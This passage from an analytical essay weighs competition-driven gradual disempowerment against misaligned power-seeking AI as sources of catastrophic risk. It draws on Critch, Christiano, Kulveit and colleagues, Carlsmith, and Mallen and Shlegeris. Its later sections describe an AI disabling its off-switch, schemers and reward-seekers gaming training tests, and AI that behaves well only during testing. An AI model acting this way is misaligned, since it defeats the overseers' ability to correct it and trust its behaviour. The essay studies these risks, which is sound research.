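| Automated companies trade with one another | Each prefers partners that answer quickly | Slow companies run out of partners |
| Regulation weakens | Governments relax rules to attract production | Strict countries lose economic weight |
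| Production crowds out human needs | Companies bid for land and water that people also need | The fastest-growing companies control more and more of both |

Incentives are enough to explain the first three stages. Every company could automate and every government could relax its rules without any of them disappearing. Many of the people in charge might regret it and support a common rule that let them all stop, like the shopkeepers who would rather close on Sundays. Critch's worried board members seem to be in this position. They lose because they understand too little of what their companies are doing and because too many people by then depend on the companies, not because people with fewer scruples have replaced them.

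The last stage needs a further explanation, because a human owner has an obvious reason to stop production before it destroys the air. In Critch's version, production continues because of the software's goals. Each company's true objective is a large and opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom, though one could loosely describe it as maximising production. This tuning is selection of behaviours in training, which would happen even without rival companies.

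The agent-centred account relies on the same premise about AI systems with goals that nobody chose. The Production Web is therefore not a pure example of a disaster in which every AI does what its owner wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano directed his objections at this part of the story.

Selection among producers is easiest to see in Critch's fastest variant, which takes little more than a year. Software organisations that bargain on their own behalf win people over by giving them free houses, then start building factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. One factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of resources. Any design that copied itself faster would soon outnumber the rest, as in the two-type rule.

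Even here, Critch says only that competition makes such factories more likely, by "selecting for agents" that produce things quickly. He is sure that a power without rivals could build them too. Cooperation among the machines does not save people either. Three of the organisations avoid conflict by dividing the Earth, but each then expands as fast as it can within its sector.

### One disaster, two explanations

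Critch explains the disaster in two ways. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded humans from control and eventually led to their extinction.

If the agents are the cause, the remedy is to ensure that all of them have strong preferences against marginalising or exterminating humans. If the pressure is the cause, the remedy is to reduce it to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considers the two remedies complementary and arguably both necessary, but says more work is needed to determine what level of pressure would be tolerable.

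This is the most direct statement that the two accounts of AI risk describe one process. But Critch's agent-focused explanation spreads responsibility over many agents, whereas the agent-centred account would apply even to a single misaligned system without rivals. Critch shows that one story can have two correct descriptions, but not that everyone who fears a misaligned agent has this story in mind or that their fear depends on competition.

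Whether the remedy aimed at agents would last depends on whether selection is at work. If companies automate only because of incentives, those with a strong enough preference for human control can accept lower profits and carry on. Under selection, those companies' share of the economy shrinks. By the two-type rule, if AI systems without the right preferences ran 1% of production and their output grew by 10% a year relative to the rest, they would run half of production after about 48 years.

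This arithmetic is why Critch's remedy requires *all* the agents to have the right preferences. Someone would also have to keep out newcomers without those preferences, which would itself limit competition. Reducing competition between companies has the opposite weakness, because it may come too late once a powerful AI system has the wrong goal.

### When institutions no longer need people

The companies Critch describes stop serving people when they no longer need them. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies the same reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People control these systems openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need their participation. AI can weaken both kinds of control at once.

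Companies need workers and customers. Workers can resign or strike, and by spending their wages they influence what companies produce. If AI does the work, people lose most of their wages and, with them, their say over production. Companies can survive without human customers by selling energy, land, computing power and machines to one another.

Culture needs people to create ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated material to change how culture evolves, and AI systems may exploit human weaknesses to manipulate people. Songs, slogans and videos meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection applies to them literally. This selection can happen without competition between companies, because a platform with no competitors would still spread whatever kept its users watching.

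The state needs taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law. A government that can get its revenue and security from machines has less reason to give citizens a say in how it governs. AI could also give the government much more influence over what people think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against the government.

Changes in one system affect the others. Suppose an insurance company replaces its clerks with AI. The clerks now pay less income tax, so the government depends more on tax from the company. When the company asks for looser rules, a minister has more to lose by refusing. The company can also pay for a large amount of material that presents automation as good for everyone. The former clerks can no longer strike and find it harder to agree on what to demand. Their weakness makes it easier to automate more jobs, including those in the government's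 own offices.

People have often used one system to correct another, for instance by voting for laws that restrain employers. They cannot easily do that if they are losing influence over both. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of influence to be global and permanent. They add that it could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes substantial resources. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss.

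Jedlička thinks people would react before events went that far. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when customers make a bank fail by withdrawing their money because they believe it is about to fail. Workers who expect AI to leave them powerless might likewise resist it while they still have power. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI. Expectations can also speed up displacement, since a company that expects its rivals to automate has a reason to do so first. Jedlička's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to assume that people would stop it.

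### Lost usefulness and competition as separate causes

Kulveit and colleagues combine two causes that could operate separately: people become less useful to companies and states, and competition punishes companies and states that keep relying on people. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) helps separate the two by comparing a future AI economy with countries that live off oil or minerals. Rulers of such countries can become rich without an educated or healthy population, so they have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

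Resource-rich states do not always neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine quote figures for Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of rulers such as Oman's to the threat of revolt. Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely, was already a well-functioning democracy when it found oil.

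Equatorial Guinea's president could neglect his people because his income did not depend on them, and no rival forced him to do so. People can therefore suffer from losing their usefulness even without competition, although a threat of revolt or a strong democracy may prevent the harm. Competition has a different effect, which depends on whether anyone needs human work.

| | People's work is needed | AI can do the work |
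|---|---|---|
| **Rivals compete** | Employers bid for workers and improve their pay | Those that spend money on people lose ground to those that do not |
| **Nobody competes** | One employer can pay little, but needs people who are fit to work | The owner can provide for people or neglect them |

Competition has often been good for people with valuable skills. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley, where companies attracted staff with high salaries, free meals and laundry services. If AI could do the work, the same companies would compete just as hard, but offering these benefits would no longer help them win. The claim that competition favours whatever escapes human control therefore holds only once people are dispensable. Competition does not make people dispensable by itself, but it encourages companies to develop the technology that does.

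Once people are dispensable, competition can make it difficult to support them. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that did not. This pressure may again work through incentives, if a government drops the payments because it fears falling behind, or through selection, if it keeps them and slowly loses influence to less generous governments. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist will eventually be displaced depends on selection. Incentives would be enough to support the weaker claim that most institutions will rely less and less on people.

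*Gradual Disempowerment* gives selection a larger role than some related work does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, gives selection a similar role but applies it to teams. It concerns people whose AI use distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not truly their own. A team of such people and their AI might still outcompete people who work without AI, because it is faster or more capable. Much important work could then express values that the team's human members would not hold by themselves. Selection here acts on ways of working, and each team may have adopted AI willingly.

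*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop that could run inside a single government. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and costly, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose practice in making decisions, which makes their judgement worse and further delegation more attractive. Citizens still vote and officials keep their titles, but eventually they can no longer contest what the AI decides. Saving time is enough incentive to sustain the loop even in a government without foreign rivals, though rivalry could speed it up.

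### Instrumental succession

In *Instrumental succession*, the geneticist Preston Estep (2026) tries to explain how AI might acquire the dispositions feared in the agent-centred account without first having a goal of its own. He starts from the thesis of instrumental convergence, which he thinks earlier writers developed for the wrong kind of machine, an AI with one fixed final goal. A current language model serves the passing goals of millions of users, and Estep compares it to a river whose water is always changing. He thinks models that appear to protect themselves are probably imitating behaviour from human texts.

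However, the companies that own these models already protect them from attack, shutdown and copying, improve their abilities, and obtain the money, chips and energy they need. Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI would do most of this for itself. Estep argues that companies will give more and more of this work to the AI until the AI, rather than its owners, has these dispositions and the agency that goes with them. He compares the process to a self-driving car that learns from a human driver and gradually takes over, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer do anything.

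As evidence that the process has begun, Estep reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The remaining engineers mainly direct and review its work. This is good evidence that Anthropic has transferred labour to AI, but transferring agency is a further step. An AI that guards a data centre on its owner's orders may stop when the owner tells it to. Estep suggests that training and everyday practice could pass on the disposition without anyone intending it, but he does not measure whether this has happened.

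In Estep's account, competition is almost entirely an incentive. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to protect and improve their systems, and rivalry between companies and countries strengthens those reasons. Estep sees some merit in Hendrycks's appeal to natural selection but doubts that AI meets enough of the usual conditions for it. He sees little sign of large populations of variants, a regular source of truly new variation, or generations that reproduce and die.

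AI can displace humans step by step without any company failing, and it could probably do so even without competitors. A monopolist would also want to keep its AI running, make it more capable and save money on staff. It would have less need to hurry, so competition affects how fast AI displaces humans more than whether it does.

Estep considers competition between powerful AI systems wasteful and dangerous, so he suggests merging them into one global system, a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Humans would keep meaningful input into its values and would themselves merge with AI. Critch wants less competition so that people can stay in control, whereas Estep regards the end of competition as a natural culmination of AI's succession.

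## Whether competition is enough without misaligned AI

Paul Christiano doubted that competition alone could produce the disaster in Critch's Production Web. In 2021 he debated this with Critch at length in the comments under Critch's post. Christiano asked what would go wrong if every automated company had an AI chief executive that did what its owners wanted.

### Where an aligned company would fail its owners

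Christiano expected such a company to automate, trade and produce much like the ones in the story, but he could not see when it would use its resources against its shareholders. Competitive pressure explains why companies produce a lot and reinvest their income, but it does not determine what anyone does with the proceeds. Workers and traders already face the same pressure, and Christiano thought most of what they make still ends up as something people want.

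Christiano made the same point about the end of the story, where farmland and oxygen run out while the machines go on getting electricity and new factories. He argued that machines working for people would put as much effort into securing food and air. An aligned chief executive would also foresee the danger and explain it to the board, which would have good reason to look for a way to avoid it. None of this happens in the story, so he suspected that its software was already misaligned.

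Critch replied that boards could give up control themselves. In this scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the members correct it when its decisions are not what they wanted. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them more and more often. Even if the software warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to try.

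Critch would have called this software imperfectly aligned, though he was willing to use Christiano's word. He treats alignment as a matter of degree, and in his scenario each board approves a small decline in alignment. Companies agree on simple aims such as higher production but not on complicated ones such as protecting human values, so the simple aims gain influence.

This answers Christiano's question, but the explanation again depends on misaligned AI. Competition explains why the board stops checking, and the harm comes from software that then does things the board would have vetoed. If the software were reliable, the board could stop meeting about how to make money and meet once a year to decide how to spend it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, similarly argues that an owner can compete by letting AI earn as much as possible without oversight.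 That is safe for the owner only if the AI hands over the money on request.

Obedient software can still hurt its owners if they give it the wrong order. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by ruining another company they own shares in. If other companies do most of the harm, one owner changing the order makes little difference. This is the same situation as on Alexander's lake, except that software runs the fish farms. It can arise without misaligned AI, but only if the owners cannot agree to stop the damage even when they see it.

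Critch then described a case in which all the AI serves its owners. Two rival societies both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about power and efficiency builds fully automated companies. These make the society more productive, and by the time the rival feels threatened, the group is too influential for the society's leaders to restrain. The rival lets a similar group grow. In both societies, people with little interest in keeping humanity alive gain power, until those people also lose control.

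Christiano asked why the power-seekers would get ahead in the first place, since people who want humanity to flourish can also automate and invest their profits to have more influence later. Critch answered that their easiest way to do this would often be to copy the power-seekers or invest in them, which would spread the power-seekers' methods. Christiano noted that this explains how an advantage grows but not where it comes from.

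Critch also thought that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves could. Christiano considered this using the example of widget makers in America and China. An American company that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for it, so competition would select against the cooperation Critch's explanation requires.

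### What it costs to spend on people

They did not reach agreement, and Christiano thought the main difference between them was quantitative. He thought human values would be an extremely small competitive disadvantage, unless it turned out to be hard to align an AI with its owner. In his example, people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

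The loss is smaller than that if growth is proportional to saving. The person's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, which is about 6,900 rather than 10,000, so they keep 69% of their original share. To lose half of it, they would have to save only about 91.5%. The table shows the results for other gaps in saving when everyone else saves 99%.

| Share of income saved | Own wealth after 10,000-fold growth of the economy | Part of original share kept | Part kept after trillion-fold growth |
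|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | × 9,100 | 91% | 76% |
| 95% | × 6,900 | 69% | 33% |
| 90% | × 4,300 | 43% | 8% |
| 75% | × 1,070 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 50% | × 105 | 1% | 1 millionth |
| 25% | × 10 | 0.1% | 1 billionth |

People who save a few percentage points less than their rivals lose little influence, but those who save 50 points less lose nearly all of it. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate while their rivals saved 99% would become ten times richer but keep only a thousandth of their influence, which is the milder of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat. The loss is larger if growth lasts longer. A trillion is 10,000 cubed, so each fraction in the last column is the cube of the one beside it.

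These figures assume that people spend a constant percentage of their income. Food, safety and a comfortable life may instead cost a roughly constant amount, which becomes trivial as wealth grows. If a group starts by spending 5% of its income on people and never raises the amount, while its rivals save everything, its share falls at first and then settles at 95% of its original level. A group that starts at 75% settles at a quarter of its original share instead of losing almost all of it. This supports Christiano's remark that a society could pay for a rapidly rising quality of life out of a small part of its initial wealth.

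The cost stays small only if the prices of the things people need rise more slowly than the economy grows. One of Kulveit's co-authors compares humans to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but these representatives cannot make money as freely as humans who work for themselves. Companies keep bidding for the land, and governments keep taxing it. Even the monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them. If the price of living space rises with the economy, people have to spend a constant or growing percentage after all. Christiano had considered whether a habitable environment might become very expensive relative to total output, but found it implausible.

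He also thought that slow differences in growth would matter less than politics. Taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the four-point gap in his example does, and a war can take far more than either. His argument therefore works only if property is secure, because a group legally entitled to keep 69% of its share could lose all of it in an invasion.

Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he expected ignoring human values to bring a larger advantage early on, while companies and states are still racing to automate. The fixed-amount calculation partly supports him, since a fixed amount spent on people takes a larger share of wealth when wealth is small. But the early race may be short. Under the two-type rule, a 10% yearly advantage that lasted three years would raise the odds in the leader's favour by only a third.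 An early advantage would decide the future only if it were much larger than that, or if the leader used it to seize something permanent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how one country or company might come to dominate the others without a war. Russia expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that land. A country or company with a brief lead in AI and robotics might similarly claim the energy and minerals of the solar system before anyone could follow, without taking anything the others already owned.

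### Colonists and locusts

For the very long run, Christiano relied on an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. The Locusts gain little advantage by devoting no resources to happiness, because the Eudaimonians can postpone theirs. They can expand at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use their resources to create worthwhile lives.

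Until then, their probes need only carry an instruction to do so later. A self-copying probe already needs a huge amount of technical and astronomical data, so Shulman suggests the instruction might take an extra billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years.

In an endless universe, even this delay would be fatal, because the Locusts would eventually surround their rivals and take nearly everything beyond them. But distant galaxies are receding, and anyone can reach only those within a few billion light years, which limits the effect of selection. The argument also requires very faithful copying, since a probe that lost the instruction would become a Locust. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to make such mutations far rarer than in living things. The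 economist Robin Hanson agreed with him, provided the Eudaimonians have enough foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, uses the example of locusts to separate two dangers that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish adequately. The first is that competition can leave all competitors worse off than they need to be. The second is that it can put good values at a disadvantage, which better coordination does not fix.

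In a simple model, two colonists each own half of one galaxy and can burn any part of it to compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total burnt. If both want galaxies for some further use, each does best by burning a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy equally and end with three-quarters of a galaxy each. If they had split it without competing, each would have a whole galaxy, so both would gladly sign an agreement not to compete.

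If one colonist is a locust with no other use for its half, it burns all of it. The other colonist's best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins 29% of the prize and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in total. The two can't reach an agreement, because the locust wants to burn resources to expand.

Carlsmith leaves open whether anyone would have such values, and he says the harm they could do depends on the physics of space travel. One commenter on his talk guessed that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future, and thought serious countermeasures would be needed if defenders in space did not have a strong enough advantage.

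### Borrowing a rival's strategy

Shulman's Eudaimonians act as the Locusts do until the end. The strategy-stealing assumption is a more general form of this idea. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence (Christiano 2019, *The strategy-stealing assumption*). Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. If an AI that wants paperclips would buy power stations and chip factories, people with aligned AI can buy them too and use the proceeds for something better. Christiano proposed the assumption for the sake of argument and described many ways it could fail.

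Some values are hard to delegate to AI. A company can check within months whether its AI has raised profits, but it takes much longer to tell whether an AI has made people's lives better. If developers therefore find it easier to build AI that pursues profit, people who want only profit get better tools than everyone else. The disadvantage to everyone else then comes from the difficulty of alignment, and competition makes that disadvantage worse.

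The researcher Wei Dai raised a related problem in reply to Christiano. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and an unaligned AI can exploit them. Christiano answered that the user need not make detailed business decisions and would only need to ask for money and continued control of the company and its profits. But he worried that people might ignore the long-term future, or hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

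Even with perfect delegation, some values would themselves put agents at a competitive disadvantage. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie or steal, and agents that have fragile human bodies to protect. A rival without those scruples or bodies has more strategies to choose from and fewer weaknesses to defend. Carlsmith considers this the clearest explanation of why the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* remains worrying even if researchers solve alignment.

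Threats of war create another disadvantage that people with perfect AI cannot remove by copying their rivals. Suppose a cautious power and a ruthless one are competing for control of the future. The cautious power values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. The ruthless power values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious power moves first. On its turn, each side can surrender, wait, or attack, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

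If the cautious power waits, the ruthless one will attack, because attacking raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. For the cautious power, waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders even though it has the same weapons as its rival. A treaty in which both sides promise to wait would not help, because it is worth only 1.5 to the ruthless power, which gets 3 without one. The side that cares more about survival therefore loses without being attacked, even if every AI is perfectly loyal.

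### Whether small errors multiply

Another reason Critch doubted that well-aligned AI would be enough is that no system is perfectly aligned. He thinks it is dangerous to treat numbers very close to 1 as if they were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Whether errors in alignment multiply like this depends on how they are connected. They multiply in a chain of delegation, where each AI passes the task to the next and preserves 99.99% of the intention it receives. After about 6,900 steps, half of the original intention is gone. But if a million companies work side by side and each satisfies 99.99% of its own owners' wishes, the total loss is still 0.01%. Multiplication also applies if any single failure would be fatal. If a million independent systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that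 they all avoid it is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Correction can also stop errors from accumulating in a chain. If somebody compares the AI with its owner's original wishes after every hundred steps and corrects any difference, its alignment never falls much below 99%. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi thinks that advanced AI might make such corrections easier than they are in human societies. People die and their successors often disagree with them, whereas software can preserve complicated values without loss. If its goals drift, its owners may be able to restore an earlier version.

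*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a middling level of alignment may not last. AI that is aligned enough would help researchers align its successors better, while less aligned AI would make little progress or sabotage the work. Critch had considered a similar possibility, that nearly aligned systems might become perfectly aligned, but doubted that it would apply to many systems.

The board meetings in Critch's scenario are a way to correct errors. His arithmetic depends on his account of competition, because small errors accumulate only if something keeps people from correcting them. For that to happen, competition would have to remove nearly all the checks. A company that would fall behind its competitors by holding a meeting every week may still be able to hold one every year, especially if a separate AI prepares it.

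### Whether AI could help rivals agree

If the trouble comes from failed bargaining, better bargaining should reduce it. Critch thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how AI-enhanced companies and countries might cooperate than by making alignment cheaper. Christiano expected alignment work to do more good, and was sceptical of most of the technical work on cooperation Critch recommended.

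*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some reason to hope that AI could help rivals reach and keep agreements. Negotiations often fail because a good agreement would require one side to reveal a secret that weakens its position, such as the least it would accept. AI delegates could exchange such secrets, report only the terms they had agreed on, and forget the rest. AI diplomats could also find deals that human negotiators have no time to look for, and "treaty bots" could enforce the terms. Two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could verify.

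The same technology would also help people who do not want to cooperate. A state could bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it too. A group reckless enough to threaten the world with an engineered disease could extort concessions from anyone who valued human lives. For Kulveit's co-author who gave the monkey example, the crux is whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent together. Cleverer diplomats might end an arms race, or they might rush to make binding threats before the other side did. Weaker parties might also reject a complicated deal for fear that it would later take away their power.

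In *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (2026), an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Nora Ammann restates the worry about competition, that groups that invest in safety, beauty and human control may systematically lose to groups that do not. She answers that cooperation can itself be a winning strategy. Agreements take a lot of effort because people have to find out the facts, work out what they want, negotiate terms and check that others keep their word. If AI made all of this much easier, a coalition could invest in common defences, become rich enough to attract new members, and outcompete groups whose members could not trust one another.

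Competition might then select for honesty and respect rather than against them. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, likewise notes that Alexander, in fearing the loss of our values, assumes that those values are unfit. The claim that competition favours whatever escapes human control needs evidence about which values help a group to compete, and those values may differ between a market and a war.

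Ammann acknowledges that her coalition would fail against an opponent with an overwhelming lead, and that it would have few resources left for anything besides weapons in a world where attack was easier than defence. The coalition also needs essentially aligned AI, since a member would gain little from easier negotiations if its AI negotiator secretly pursued the AI's own goals. Progress on alignment and on bargaining may therefore depend on each other more than Christiano and Critch's disagreement about priorities suggests.

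Assadi names three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore their rivals. He finds it difficult to see how people could choose their future if none of these held. Someone who gives each condition a 60% chance of holding, given that the previous ones fail, should put the chance that all three fail at 6.4%. Dismissing the danger requires being very confident that at least one condition will hold.

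### How much misalignment the structural account needs

The structural account does not need misaligned AI to explain how *most* people could lose power. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, income goes to whoever owns the machines. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that this could leave a small number of capital owners, executives and officials with extreme power, even if none of them set out to seize it. Some humans would still be in control, though, so this conclusion is weaker than the one Kulveit and colleagues draw.

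The claim that *everybody* could lose control is harder to support. If alignment were solved, the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them that they were about to lose everything. They would be few enough to negotiate, and their repeated dealings would make cooperation easier to sustain. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* guesses that all humans losing control despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

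That figure is only a guess, and even a small group can fail to agree, as the few governments that went to war in 1914 did. War is the most plausible way for perfectly obedient AI to leave everyone worse off, because it removes the secure property that Christiano's savings example depends on. It could also happen if some of the owners wanted growth for its own sake. Their AI would be aligned with them, and the rest of humanity could not bargain with these owners.

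A small amount of misalignment makes the structural account much stronger. Without seeking power, an AI could flatter its users, play down distant risks, and spend some of its earnings on aims that nobody else values. Companies might still use it because it was fast, and customers might prefer it because it was pleasant. People would own less and understand less each year, and the AI advisers that could have warned them would have the same faults. This could happen without any single AI defeating anyone, because competition would keep in use faulty systems that people would otherwise have repaired.

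So the structural account does not need the power-seeking agent of the agent-centred account, but it cannot easily do without misalignment altogether. Competition between owners whose AI reliably serves them threatens everyone only if it is violent or the owners are indifferent to human welfare. Ordinary commercial pressure may be enough if AI serves its owners slightly badly and the pressure stops people from correcting the fault for long enough.

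## Whether the misaligned-agent argument needs competition

The structural account cannot easily do without misaligned AI. The agent-centred account may in turn need competition to explain where misaligned AI comes from, or why anybody would release it. One way to test this is to drop the assumption of competition and see how much of the agent-centred argument still holds.

### Why almost any goal would call for power

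The oldest part of the argument involves only one machine. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while it was off. It would also try to get more computing power and protect its goal from changes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which extends the reasoning to nearly any final goal.

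Boudry, in Quillette, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of fetching the coffee if it stays on, and a 20% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 72%, and disabling the switch would raise that to 90%. The gain would be the same if its errand were to post a letter. This calculation doesn't involve other robots, so the robot has this reason to disable the switch even if it is the only one in the world.

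The robot's reason to disable the switch can also be very weak. If the chance of a shutdown is only one in a thousand, disabling the switch raises the robot's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even a slight preference for obeying people would outweigh that. A robot that cared enough about obedience would leave the switch alone in the first case too. The argument therefore also needs the claim that developers cannot reliably give an AI such a preference.

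Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make that claim central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their view, a superintelligent AI with even slightly strange goals would have Omohundro's reasons to gather power, and the ability to do so. They apply this to any group that builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so they think a cautious developer with no rivals would be as fatal as a reckless race. Rivalry matters to them mainly because a ban in one country would leave others free to build it.

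Boudry finds it strange that people who fear dominant AI usually rely on instrumental convergence. He argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. He may be right that natural selection provides the better argument, but if most agent-centred writers ignore it, as he complains, their own argument can hardly depend on it.

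### One careful developer

In a hypothetical case, one developer is building the only advanced AI in the world. The developer has no rivals or impatient investors, and nobody is trying to steal its work. It wants to cure diseases and would rather wait ten years than take a serious risk.

Much of the present danger would disappear if there were only one AI developer. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also thinks slowing down would have serious drawbacks, partly because a powerful system that a company held back might leak or be stolen. A lone developer would not have to worry about leaks or theft.

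Other difficulties remain, because the developer still wants AI that can carry out long and difficult research, trains it by scoring its behaviour, and has to judge the result from tests. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better scoring to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to find a better approach.

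A careful developer that understood those odds would not switch the AI on. The story therefore ends in disaster only if the developer wrongly thinks its AI is safe, or if the AI escapes during development.

### Where competition enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's six premises make it possible to identify where the misaligned-agent argument depends on competition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

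| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | What competition adds | What remains with one careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents by 2070 | 65% | Money and speed | The technology, perhaps later |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Fear of falling behind | The value of the work AI can do |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Less time to find safe designs | The difficulty of choosing an AI's goals |
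| Some unsafe agents seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | Release despite doubts | Faults that tests miss |
| The problem grows until humanity loses power | 40% | Pressure to keep faulty systems running | Systems too capable to contain |
| That outcome is a catastrophe | 95% | Nothing | The whole premise |

The estimates multiply to about 5%, a figure Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that removing competition would halve the fourth and fifth estimates. The total would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. Competition would then account for three-quarters of the risk without being a core premise, since the argument would still have the same six premises and the same conclusion.

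The table answers two separate questions. The first is why misaligned AI comes to exist, which the third premise attributes to a technical difficulty. The second is why somebody builds such AI early and releases it. Rivalry is a good explanation for that, but so are overconfidence, ambition and honest error. The racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman deals only with release, since it assumes that an AI built without precautions may go wrong.

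*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a slightly different set of claims. One of its preconditions is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and will know whether they are in training or in use. Even a patient developer could then make an honest mistake about a system that behaved well only during tests. Whether training would produce such a system depends on what training rewards.

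### Training as a kind of selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", internal computations that influence its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which scores an AI's attempts at a task, a pattern gains influence when it leads to high scores. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions the AI expects to bring about a particular result. This is only a way of predicting behaviour and does not require the AI to want anything in the human sense.

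Their example is an AI that writes code and is scored on how many tests the code passes and on the verdict of a second AI model. Very different motivations could earn a top score. A "reward-seeker" wants the high score itself. A "schemer" wants something outside training, such as a world full of paperclips, and tries to score well because only successful systems go on to influence the world. An AI could also have a set of narrow habits, such as satisfying the tests in one kind of task and the second model in another.

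Training acts on behaviour, so it cannot separate motives that produce the same behaviour. The outcome then depends on which motives were likely to form, and Mallen and Shlegeris list considerations that favour different motives. There are far more long-term goals that lead to scheming than ways of wanting a high score. But a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out why a high score would serve a distant goal, and training may favour that shortcut. Models also keep many of the habits they learned from human text.

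The motive that developers intend can be at a disadvantage. Suppose 2% of the coding tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer. An AI that always writes correct code passes 98% of the tests, while one that writes whatever passes will pass them all. If training multiplied the odds in proportion to these scores, a motive to pass tests that began with 1% of the influence would match the intended motive's influence after about 227 rounds. Real training is messier, because an AI that never happens to try the wrong answer never gets the extra marks. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models miss rewarded ways of cheating for this reason.

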